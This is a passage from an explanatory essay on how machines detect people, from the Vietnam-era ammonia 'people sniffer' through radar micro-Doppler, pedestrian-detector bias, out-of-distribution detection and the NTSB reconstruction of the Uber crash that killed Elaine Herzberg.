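Suppose a soldier gives off a milligram of ammonia an hour, the wind blows at 2 metres a second, and the plume 100 metres downwind is 20 metres wide and 10 metres high. The ammonia concentration there would be about 0.7 billionths of a gram per cubic metre, or one part per trillion. The system that Shelton's laboratory later used to calibrate detectors went down to one part per billion, which is a thousand times higher. Even a hundred soldiers would produce only a tenth of one part per billion. Soil, rotting leaves and animals also give off ammonia.

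The developers had their own evidence, from Panama. A soldier carrying the backpack version walked down a trail past a staged ambush and dropped a card wherever he thought he had a signal. He repeated this all day, and the cards formed a bell curve centred on the ambush. Baldeschwieler found that the walks had become shorter as the day grew warmer, and he thought the curve showed only how far people had been willing to walk.

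### Why the army trusted it anyway

Kirby writes that the people sniffer was the second most reliable means of detecting enemy troops, after seeing them, and cites an August 1969 report by the 25th Infantry Division. In *'People Sniffer' Flushes Enemy* (1967), an operator with another division said that crews had found something "just about every time". The declassified *July 31, 1969. Operational Report of HQ, II Field Force Vietnam* (2020) records that one unit's sniffer flying hours rose from 87 to 184 in a single quarter. The increase came mostly from missions flown for other units, so it shows demand for the sniffer rather than its accuracy.

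Part of the explanation is that the machine did detect something. Baldeschwieler called the ammonia theory "completely fallacious", but he also concluded that the machine was very effective at finding large groups where the air was otherwise clean. Soldiers cooked on small charcoal stoves and ran generators, and both release particles. In General Electric's clean test chambers, the machine could tell smokers from non-smokers, which fits detecting smoke better than detecting bodies. If Baldeschwieler was right, the fires were probably more effective decoys than the buckets of urine.

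The crews also usually searched thinly populated land where intelligence already pointed to enemy troops. If six in ten of the patches they searched held soldiers or bunkers (an invented figure), about six in ten detections from a needle moving at random would have been correct. Low, slow helicopters also attracted gunfire. Keever reports that bullets often hit them before the sniffer had registered anything, and that crews counted being shot at as confirmation.

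Kirby describes one mission as a success, although the crews would presumably have noticed the enemy even with the sniffer switched off. Photographs and infrared images had suggested that two North Vietnamese divisions might be near Cam Duc, and a sniffer flight went to check. The flight confirmed that troops were there, but by the end the helicopters had fired all their ammunition and one was badly damaged.

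Crews took dead soldiers and destroyed bunkers as proof that the machine worked. These finds did not show how often it missed people, which crews could have counted only by also searching places where the needle had stayed low. The ranking "second most reliable" is also weak evidence, because the sniffer's competitors, radar and infrared, could not penetrate the canopy. An officer could reasonably rate the sniffer above them even while a chemist showed that it did not detect what its makers said it did.

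### What an odour plume can show

A smell shows that a source was upwind at some time, but it does not identify the source. Its strength does not give the distance either, because a small source nearby and a large one far away can produce the same concentration, so the sniffer could not tell one person from 500.

Real plumes are also patchier than the formula implies. Eddies tear them into strands separated by clean air, so a sensor directly downwind of a person can detect nothing for several seconds. A changing wind also bends the plume, so the breeze at the sensor may no longer be coming from the direction of the source. Shelton describes the usual remedy as moving the sensor around until it responds, then working upwind. Male moths find females in much the same way, flying upwind while they can smell the scent and from side to side when they lose it. A machine that cannot move, or has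 to decide at once, cannot gather this extra information.

### Electronic noses and carbon dioxide

An electronic nose combines several imperfect sensors to compensate for their poor specificity. Each sensor reacts to many substances, but to different degrees, and software compares the whole pattern of responses with stored patterns. The principle predates the term "electronic nose". Shelton's laboratory tested an explosives detector that gave a medium response to grapefruit at 50 °C and none at 100 °C, while gelatin dynamite produced a strong response at both temperatures. Neither substance could have been identified from the 50 °C reading alone, but the two readings together distinguish them.

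The patterns are much less dependable outdoors, where humidity changes many sensors' readings, sensors drift with age, and several plumes may arrive mixed together. A stored pattern for "person" would also have to cover people who have just eaten, smoked, washed or spent a week under rubble. CIA's *Human Scent and Detection* describes a 1924 experiment in which the physiologist L. Löhner tested whether people could tell individuals apart by odour. To limit this kind of variation, he gave all his volunteers the same diet and had them bathe before every test, but these conditions can't be controlled for earthquake survivors.

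Rescuers and border officers often look for carbon dioxide instead, because people breathe out a lot of it. An adult at rest produces roughly 18 litres an hour. In a sealed gap of two cubic metres, that adds about 9,000 parts per million in the first hour, compared with about 430 in outdoor air. A probe pushed into the rubble or the back of a closed lorry can easily detect the difference. In the open, 100 metres downwind in the same breeze as before, that person adds about a hundredth of one part per million, which is too little to be useful.

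Carbon dioxide can come from a trapped person, but also from a trapped dog, smouldering timber, rotting food or a lorryload of vegetables. Engineers have therefore added sensors for acetone, isoprene and ammonia, which people also give off, and tested the combined sensors on volunteers in closed chambers. Other mammals give off these substances too, so detecting them together makes it more likely that a living body is present but doesn't show whether it is human.

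### Antennae, bedbugs and dogs

Some of the most specific sensors are living tissue, such as insect antennae, which produce electrical signals when certain molecules reach them. Two teams have put moth antennae on drones, though neither was trying to find people. In 2020 engineers at the University of Washington mounted a living antenna on a small drone, which then flew towards the source of a scent. In 2025 a Japanese team reported a drone that used silkworm moth antennae to locate a source of moth pheromone from a few metres away.

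Some mosquitoes seek out people and can tell them from other mammals by smell. Researchers at Princeton University reported in 2022 that human odour is unusually rich in certain long-chain aldehydes, and that the brains of *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes respond to this difference. The air therefore contains the information that the people sniffer lacked. To use it, an instrument would have to measure the proportions of several compounds at very low concentrations while the wind mixes in other odours.

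No published field trial seems to have measured how often an electronic or insect-based nose mistakes another mammal for a person. So it seems no one has yet shown that these devices can tell people from other mammals outside a laboratory, by smell alone and with a known error rate.

The army had also considered insects. Hungry Mexican bedbugs become excited at very low concentrations of human odour, but Shelton reports that it was hard to keep them at the right level of hunger, and hard to study them seriously while everyone was laughing. It was also hard to persuade a soldier to carry them on a stick ahead of his squad.

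Dogs are the obvious alternative, but their performance also depends heavily on the concentration of the scent. Shelton's laboratory had three trained dogs check three funnels for vapour from an ingredient of dynamite. They found every strong sample and raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of the trials without a sample. At 110 parts per billion they were right 55 per cent of the time, and at 40 parts per billion only 33 per cent. Random guessing would have found 29 per cent of the samples. Dogs are less interested in explosives than in people, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a dog can find a person.

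American researchers in South Vietnam also tried marking people with a scent that dogs could detect. *The Use of a Marking Agent for Identification by Dogs* describes an experiment with dogs trained to find people marked with squalene, an oily compound. A marker avoids the problem of distinguishing people from buffalo, but only for people someone has already marked. The researchers also had to measure how long squalene stayed on vegetation, because a dog could respond to a leaf that a marked person had brushed against.

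## Recognising people by shape and movement

A goat and a child are both warm and both breathe out carbon dioxide, but their outlines and movements differ. Radar can measure movement, and software can search camera images for outlines. Most machines that have to avoid people rely on at least one of these methods.

### How radar measures movement

A radar transmits radio waves and receives their echoes. If something is approaching, its echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency, and if it is moving away, at a slightly lower one. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as an ambulance passes. The size of the shift is

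f = 2v/λ

where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. The 2 is there because the movement changes the length of both the outward and the return journey.

Many car radars work at 77 GHz, which gives a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres. For someone walking straight towards the car at 1.4 metres a second,

f = 2 × 1.4 / 0.0039 ≈ 720 Hz

That is about a hundred-millionth of the transmitted frequency. The radar can still measure it because its circuits combine the echo with the outgoing signal and keep only the difference in frequency.

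The formula includes only movement towards or away from the radar. Someone crossing the road directly in front of a car is moving sideways, so their body produces almost no shift of its own. At 25 mph, the car's movement gives everything fixed to the ground straight ahead a shift of about 5,700 Hz, which the software has to subtract. The pedestrian then has much the same Doppler reading as a lamp post.

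### Two legs or four

A walker's torso moves at a fairly steady speed, but each foot stops on the ground and then swings forward much faster than the body. A foot moving at 4 metres a second adds a radar echo shifted by about 2,050 Hz. Engineers call these additional shifts micro-Doppler. Software divides the echo into short slices and calculates the frequencies in each, producing a chart of speed against time called a spectrogram. In *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019), a pedestrian's spectrogram contains distinct traces from the feet, legs, arms and torso. The torso's trace is the strongest.

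People swing two long legs in turn and their arms in the opposite rhythm. A dog has four shorter legs and no arms, and takes more steps to cover the same ground, so its radar traces are usually closer together and overlap more. Engineers have worked for years on telling the two apart. *Range-Max Enhanced Ultra-Wideband Micro-Doppler Signatures of Behind Wall Indoor Human Activities* (2020) cites a thesis on distinguishing humans from dogs by radar and a study of humans and animals "in an operational environment".

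However, the pattern is characteristic of a way of walking rather than a species. A wheelchair user's legs do not swing, and a crawling toddler moves on all fours. Software that accepted only the usual two-legged pattern could miss both.

Most car radars cannot supply the full pattern. They typically output a sparse set of reflecting points, each with a position and a speed, according to *Motion Classification and Height Estimation of Pedestrians Using Sparse Radar Data* (2021). The speeds of these points still rise and fall as the limbs swing, and the paper uses this variation to classify pedestrians' activities and estimate their height. The height estimate works only for people who are walking.

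Micro-Doppler is poor at locating things, as *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes, so engineers mostly use it to classify something the machine has already located. When two people walk close together, their micro-Doppler patterns mix. In *Radar Human Motion Classification Using Multi-Antenna System*, Schooley and Hamza (2021) used four receiving antennas so that software could separate echoes by the direction they came from. This let them distinguish two people walking close together in opposite directions.

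Recording a person's walking pattern also takes time. A full stride lasts about a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels 11 metres. A car that waited for a whole stride before braking would often brake too late.

### Standing still

When a person stops walking, the pattern from the limbs disappears and only small movements remain. If the chest rises 5 millimetres over two seconds as the person breathes in, it moves at 2.5 millimetres a second and produces a Doppler shift of about 1.3 Hz, compared with 720 Hz when the person was walking.

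Radars built to detect breathing therefore measure the echo's phase, its position within the cycle of the wave. If the chest moves a distance d, the phase changes by 4πd/λ, where λ is the wavelength. A heartbeat that moves the skin by 0.3 millimetres changes the phase of a 77 GHz echo by about 55 degrees, which is easy to measure if nothing else is moving. The rescue radar that works through concrete relies on the same small movements.

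But something else is usually moving too. The shaking of a car or delivery robot is larger than the movement a heartbeat causes in the skin, so detecting heartbeats by radar works better when the radar stays still. Some carmakers install a radar inside the cabin to detect a baby left behind in a parked car. It may also respond to a dog's breathing, but a dog left in a car on a hot day needs help too. Radar on a moving robot could measure the distance to the girl crouching over her snail, and perhaps her rough size, but it would provide little evidence that she was alive.

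### How software learns a human outline

A camera-based detector learns to recognise people from thousands of pictures in which humans have drawn boxes around the pedestrians, rather than from a written description of a person's shape. Its neural network starts with more or less random internal values and produces its own boxes, each with a confidence score. A training program measures how far these are from the human-drawn boxes, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

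Training reinforces whatever reduces the error on those pictures, and looking for an upright outline, with a head at the top and two legs at the bottom, reduces it a lot. Like the crouching girl, a person lying down, wearing a large costume or using a walking frame may match that outline poorly. An object, such as the bicycle the woman in Tempe was wheeling, can also change the outline. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, warns that such a system can do well on its training data but behave unpredictably when it encounters something outside that data.

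US Marines exploited this gap in a test that Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which Business Insider summarises. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent six days with Marines training a robot to detect people. Eight Marines then placed it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole time, and another carried branches from a fir tree. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) says the somersaulting pair and the pair under the box both approached undetected.

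The detector had learned from people walking, as HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* explains, and somersaulting Marines have no steady upright outline. The cardboard box caused a different sort of failure because it hid the outline altogether, so more pictures of people would not have helped much. A human guard would have realised that someone was moving the box. The robot's sensors may well have registered it, but its software had no rule that connected a moving box with a person inside.

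HotHardware traces the anecdotes to a single source, whom Scharre's book calls Phil. Because they include no count of attempts, they show that a detector can fail in this way but not how often. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the experiment was part of a DARPA programme called Squad X, so the robot was a research system and not one that the army relied on.

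### The wheelchair that went backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described a similar failure involving someone who, unlike the Marines, was not trying to fool the machine. She tested software for driverless cars in a simulated road junction, using footage of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The software directed the car to drive on, which would have run the friend over.

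Moura retells what is evidently the same test, without naming Treviranus, and calls it anecdotal evidence. In Moura's version, the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. Treviranus has said that when she came back after the developers had trained the software on more wheelchair users, it ran her friend over with greater confidence. She offered a different explanation, guessing that the software had learned which way wheelchairs normally go and predicted that this one would move out of the car's path.

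The two explanations call for different fixes. More pictures of wheelchair users might well help if the software did not classify the friend as a person. But if it predicted that she would travel in the direction she was facing, more pictures of people wheeling themselves forwards would make the error worse. No published error rate or technical description shows which explanation is correct. Human strangers recognise that someone is in the chair, but they also misread this way of moving and may grab the chair and push its user back onto the pavement.

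Moura wants developers to include more disabled people in their data, with a range of ages, backgrounds and disabilities. The brief also warns that collecting such data can expose people to surveillance and discrimination, so it does not present more data as a complete answer.

### Whom detectors miss most often

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how miss rates differ between groups of pedestrians. They tested four detectors that find many kinds of object and four that find only pedestrians, using 8,311 street images from four collections, all taken by cameras on vehicles. Two people independently labelled the pedestrians as adult or child and as male or female, and one of the collections already had labels for skin tone.

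A detector scored a hit if its box matched the human-drawn box closely enough, with the shared area making up more than half of the area that the two boxes covered together. Otherwise the pedestrian counted as missed. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians whom the detector missed:

miss rate = 1 − hits / (hits + misses)

The first version of the paper had the title *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*. The team later revised both the results and the title:

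| Average over eight detectors | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Adults missed | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Children missed | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Gap between light and dark skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

So the result in the original title has almost disappeared, but it had already spread, partly through King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*.

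The original gap came entirely from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. For the other six, the gap averaged only about a quarter of a percentage point. YOLOX and RetinaNet missed 8 and 11 per cent of light-skinned pedestrians, but both missed 38.78 per cent of dark-skinned ones, and that exact match looks more like a processing error than a coincidence. When the revised version sorts the images by contrast, neither detector misses more than 5.3 per cent of dark-skinned pedestrians at any contrast level.

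Skin tone may still affect detection. Moura cites earlier research that found standard detectors less precise for pedestrians with darker skin. But the 7.52-point figure is no longer good evidence of such an effect.

The gap between children and adults remained after the revision, and it also appears in good detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate of the eight, missed 26 per cent of the children and about 5 per cent of the adults. PRNet, the least accurate, missed 61 per cent of the children and about 44 per cent of the adults. A company that switched from PRNet to Faster R-CNN would miss far fewer children, but it would be about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, up from about 1.4 times.

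Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not compare children with adults who appeared equally small, so a shortage of children in the training pictures could also contribute. The cause matters because a child missed only because she is far away becomes easier to detect as the car gets closer, while a child whose shape is unfamiliar to the detector may not.

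The team also checked whether the shortage of children in its test images (591, against 19,524 adults) had distorted the result. It removed four-fifths of the adults at random, and the gap hardly changed. This check is weaker than it sounds, because removing adults at random should not change how often a detector misses an adult. It also does not test the effect of the detectors' training images.

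The detectors missed both adults and children more often at night. In the first version, the average miss rate rose from 22 per cent by day to 42 per cent at night for adults, and from 44 to 68 per cent for children. The night figure for children is uncertain because the published percentages imply that the night images included only 71 children. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day but missed women more often at night, by 3.5 percentage points in the first version. There was also a gap at night in the revised version.

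These rates don't measure how often a car would fail to brake, because a car usually combines its images with readings from other sensors and may run better software than these eight detectors. It also has many images to work with, but a detector can repeat the same error from frame to frame, as the one in the deer study did.

The test was also lenient in one respect, because the team labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. At the distance where a 1.75-metre adult is 50 pixels tall, a 1.1-metre child is about 31 pixels tall and is excluded. A child stepping out from behind a parked SUV would probably have been excluded too. The team also did not test for disability, which it considered too hard to identify consistently in pictures from a vehicle's camera.

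### Reflective clothing

Tests of whole cars avoid some of these problems because they measure whether the car brakes. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The cars drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing at right angles to their path, the direction that gives Doppler radar the least movement to measure.

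The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' clothing. The team ran the tests with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with 20 lux, the level the federal government recommends for crossings.

*High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Subaru Forester hit it once. When the dummy wore the reflective strips, the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down, whatever the lighting. The Honda also hit the dummy every time it wore the reflective jacket, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems cant see people* (2025).

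These strips help human drivers because the ones on the joints move in the rhythm of walking, and a driver can recognise a person from that movement alone. Kidd makes this point in Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing IIHS says*, and adds that the strips did not have the same effect on the cars tested. The crash tests cannot show why. The strips may have reflected so much headlight glare that they broke up the wearer's outline in the camera image, or the software may have learned to ignore bright reflective shapes because so many are road signs.

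Poor lighting was only part of the explanation. When the dummy wore black and there was no street lighting, the Honda and the Mazda slowed substantially with their headlights on high beam. On low beam, one did not slow and the other lost less than a third of its speed. Both cars could therefore detect a dummy in black on an unlit road if their headlights gave enough light, but they did not brake for a dummy wearing strips designed to make people easier to see.

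The Honda had earned a rating of "advanced" in the institute's earlier tests of avoiding pedestrians at night, and the Subaru had earned the top rating, "superior" (Carrier Management, 2025). The dummies in the standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda's good result with that outfit was a poor predictor of how it would respond to a road worker.

Three models are a small sample, and newer cars seem to do better at night. The motoring organisation AAA found that the cars it tested avoided a pedestrian dummy in none of its night runs in 2019 but in 60 per cent of them in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal. The effect of high-visibility clothing was still unpredictable, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so someone wearing it to change a tyre at the roadside cannot know whether it will help an approaching car detect them.

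On the road, the benefit of these systems also depends heavily on light. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that they reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but that their effect on dark roads is negligible. Most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

### When Google Photos labelled people as gorillas

In all these tests, the error was missing a person, but software can also detect a person and label them as an animal. On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, was looking through his pictures in Google Photos, an app that sorts photographs by content. It had correctly labelled his brother's graduation, but had labelled a series of photographs of Alciné and a friend at a concert as "gorilla". Alciné pointed out in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* that people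 have long used such comparisons to insult Black people.

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology later told The New York Times that the company had not put enough photographs of Black people in its training collection (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). The Marines' robot had the same weakness, although these people were doing nothing unusual, just posing for photographs.

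Google apologised and blocked the label. In a later Wired article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson confirmed that the company had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The block was still in place in May 2023. When the New York Times searched a collection of 44 images, the app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the primates, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

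Other companies have had similar problems. Facebook apologised in 2021 and switched off a feature that had asked viewers of a video of Black men whether they wanted more "videos about primates". The video had been online for more than a year, according to WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software* records that Apple's photo app also seemed to avoid labelling primates in 2023, that Microsoft's OneDrive identified no animals, and that Amazon's labels were too general.

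Photographs of gorillas are much rarer than photographs of people, and this difference in base rates helps to explain why the label stayed switched off for eight years even as image recognition improved. In an invented example, a million photographs include 10 of gorillas and 300,000 of people, and the software recognises every gorilla but mislabels one person in 10,000 as a gorilla. It will apply the label to 10 gorillas and 30 people, so three out of four "gorillas" will be human. Even if better training made the error a hundred times rarer, an app with billions of photographs would still label thousands of people as gorillas.

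Blocking the label "gorilla" completely prevents that insult, but the software then misses every real gorilla and gets no better at telling people from apes. Google could accept this because very few of its customers need to find a gorilla. The manufacturer of a machine that kills wild boar could not block the label "boar", because the machine needs it to identify its targets.

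## People who fit none of the machine's categories

A classifier with a fixed list of categories has to assign everything it processes to one of them. If the list contains only cars, pedestrians, buildings and road, the classifier has to label a fallen branch, a cow or a Marine under a cardboard box as one of those four. It relies on what engineers call the closed-set assumption, that everything the machine encounters belongs to a category it already has.

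*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an armchair standing on a road. A closed-set network, which sorts lidar points (laser distance measurements) into a fixed set of categories, labelled the armchair "road". This error is especially dangerous because a car is supposed to drive on anything labelled road.

### Percentages that always add up to 100

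Most classifiers calculate a raw score z for each category, then convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose something scores 2 for car, 1 for pedestrian and 0 for road. Softmax turns these scores into 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Something that matches all three far worse might score −8, −9 and −10 and get the same percentages, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. So "67 per cent car" means that "car" fits better than the other options, though it may still fit very badly.

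Open-set recognition drops the closed-set assumption, so the classifier still sorts familiar things into categories but can also reject something that fits none of them. The delivery robot that gave the crouching girl a score of 20 per cent for "unknown" had such an option. Out-of-distribution detection instead measures how far something differs from the training data, and the machine treats anything above a threshold as unfamiliar, whatever label the classifier would have given it.

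The two ideas overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) associate open-set methods with training data that may already contain unlabelled examples of the unknown objects. For their own tests, they wanted objects completely absent from training.

### Adding outputs for the unknown

Developers need examples of unknown things to train a network to output "unknown". Li and colleagues create some with software that picks a random patch of road in a lidar scan, raises part of it into smooth, irregular bumps, and marks the largest connected lump as unknown. They also use real objects that the dataset leaves out of its categories, such as rubbish bins and parking meters. They treat these as less certain examples because there are only a few kinds, which the network could memorise.

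The network has two outputs for each known category, one for the category itself and one that represents unknown things. For each lidar point, the software then calculates

score = log(Σ exp(z) over all outputs / Σ exp(z) over the known categories)

This depends only on the share of the softmax total that goes to the known categories. If they get 75 per cent, the score is 0.29, and if they get 25 per cent, it is 1.39. The software multiplies the score by a learned correction, because points on roads and buildings vastly outnumber points on bicycles and this imbalance distorts the network's confidence. A point whose score exceeds the threshold counts as unknown. (Li and colleagues call the method out-of-distribution detection, but it works much like an open-set recogniser, since the network keeps its known categories and has extra outputs for everything else.)

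They tested the method on Nekrasov and colleagues' lidar scans, which include buckets, chairs and surfboards on roads. It achieved an average precision of 61.31 per cent, more than ten times the previous best. Average precision summarises what share of the flagged points are truly anomalous as the threshold is lowered to catch more anomalies. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists two older methods that scored 6.94 and 0.17 per cent on a smaller set of the same scans.

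### Checking whether any known category fits

PixOOD, an out-of-distribution method for camera images, needs no examples of unknown things. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works:

1. The software divides the image into small square patches, and a pretrained network converts each patch into a list of numbers.
2. For each of 19 known categories, it calculates how strongly the patch resembles that category and how far it is from the nearest of 1,000 stored typical examples.
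3. It compares this pair of values with those of genuine training patches and produces a fit between 0 and 1. A fit of 0.05 means that only 5 per cent of the genuine patches fitted the category as badly or worse.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the best fit in any category.

If a patch of the crouching girl's raincoat had a fit of 0.05 for "person", 0.02 for "road" and less for everything else, its anomaly score would be 0.95. The software would flag her as something strange, which may be enough to stop a car. But if the grey cloth had a fit of 0.6 for "road", the score would drop to 0.4 and the software might miss her.

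The original program was too slow for a moving car. It processed about four images a second on a small onboard computer, so a car at 45 mph would travel nearly 5 metres between results. De Martino and colleagues rewrote it to process up to 75 images a second.

### Results on road scenes

Researchers compare these methods on collections of street images with the anomalous pixels marked by hand. Progress has been fast. On one collection, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, the simplest score (1 minus the highest softmax percentage) has an average precision of 40.34 per cent, while *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.12 per cent for a newer method.

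But a method that does well on one collection can do badly on another. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, compare their own detector with PixOOD and others. The false-alarm rate below is the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the anomalous ones:

| Collection | LARAD: average precision | LARAD: false alarms | PixOOD: average precision | PixOOD: false alarms |
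|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.59% | 2.51% | 68.88% | 54.33% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 90.61% | 0.07% | 88.90% | 0.30% |
| RoadAnomaly | 94.13% | 3.96% | 96.39% | 4.30% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 77.81% | 11.58% | 93.55% | 0.54% |

LARAD's training images contain ordinary background objects that Mu and colleagues moved onto the road, because earlier detectors responded to unfamiliar textures and could miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. They attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to that dataset's many very small, isolated obstacles. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a method needing no extra training scored 92.83 per cent on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies, with 2.89 per cent false alarms.

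The usual scoring rules make all these detectors look better than they are, because they generally ignore everything beyond the road and pavement. When de Martino and colleagues scored a version of PixOOD on whole Lost and Found images, its average precision fell from 87.46 to 0.20 per cent and its false-alarm rate rose from 1.81 to 70.49 per cent. The whole-image figures exaggerate the problem, because a car can ignore the sky. But the car's software first has to identify the road, and a person about to step off a planted central reservation is still outside that area.

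The collections also contain hardly any evidence about people. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) excludes sequences in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because both belong to known categories. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of such datasets, notes the same exclusion. Nekrasov and colleagues likewise count pedestrians as known. Excluding them makes sense for a test of unknown objects, but a detector could score 97 per cent and still miss every person whose shape the classifier does not recognise.

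### Elaine Herzberg and the label "other"

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a category for unknown things. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 pm, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a converted Volvo SUV with one operator on board, was approaching at about 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, reconstructs what the software did.

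The software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted each object's path from its previous positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

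Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded the previous positions and treated Herzberg as something new:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
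| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

She walked steadily across the road from the car's left to its right. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved more than 2 metres sideways between the first detection and 3.9 seconds before impact, which neither a parked object nor a car keeping to its lane would do.

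The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, but the lack of a crosswalk is probably not the reason. The NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* says the software failed to do so "because" she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and one passage of the final report repeats this. Elsewhere, the final report explains more precisely that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but gave them no explicit goal. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, provided that it kept detecting them and kept the label "pedestrian", so a correct label would have helped Herzberg only if it had been stable.

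### Whether the car could have stopped

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point where it hit her and moving at 20 metres a second. Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking therefore took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, during which the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15.1 metres a second. The rest of the stop would have taken

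15.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The total is 42 metres, so the car could have stopped with 32 metres to spare. It could have waited until a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped in time. At that moment the software was predicting that a bicycle would continue along the left lane.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when about 22 metres remained and the car needed about 40 to stop within its braking limits. It never braked hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, for any emergency that required braking beyond those limits. During the pause, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber said it had added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The car did not warn the operator when the pause began.

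When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time under Uber's braking limits. Police tests showed, however, that its brakes could produce 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², so immediate full braking would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. That margin is too small to rely on, since real brakes take time to respond. With a quarter-second delay, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph. If Uber had removed only the pause before braking and kept the limits, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so the slow build-up of braking probably mattered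 more than the pause.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the car had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

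### The operator and the software

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, including nearly all of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

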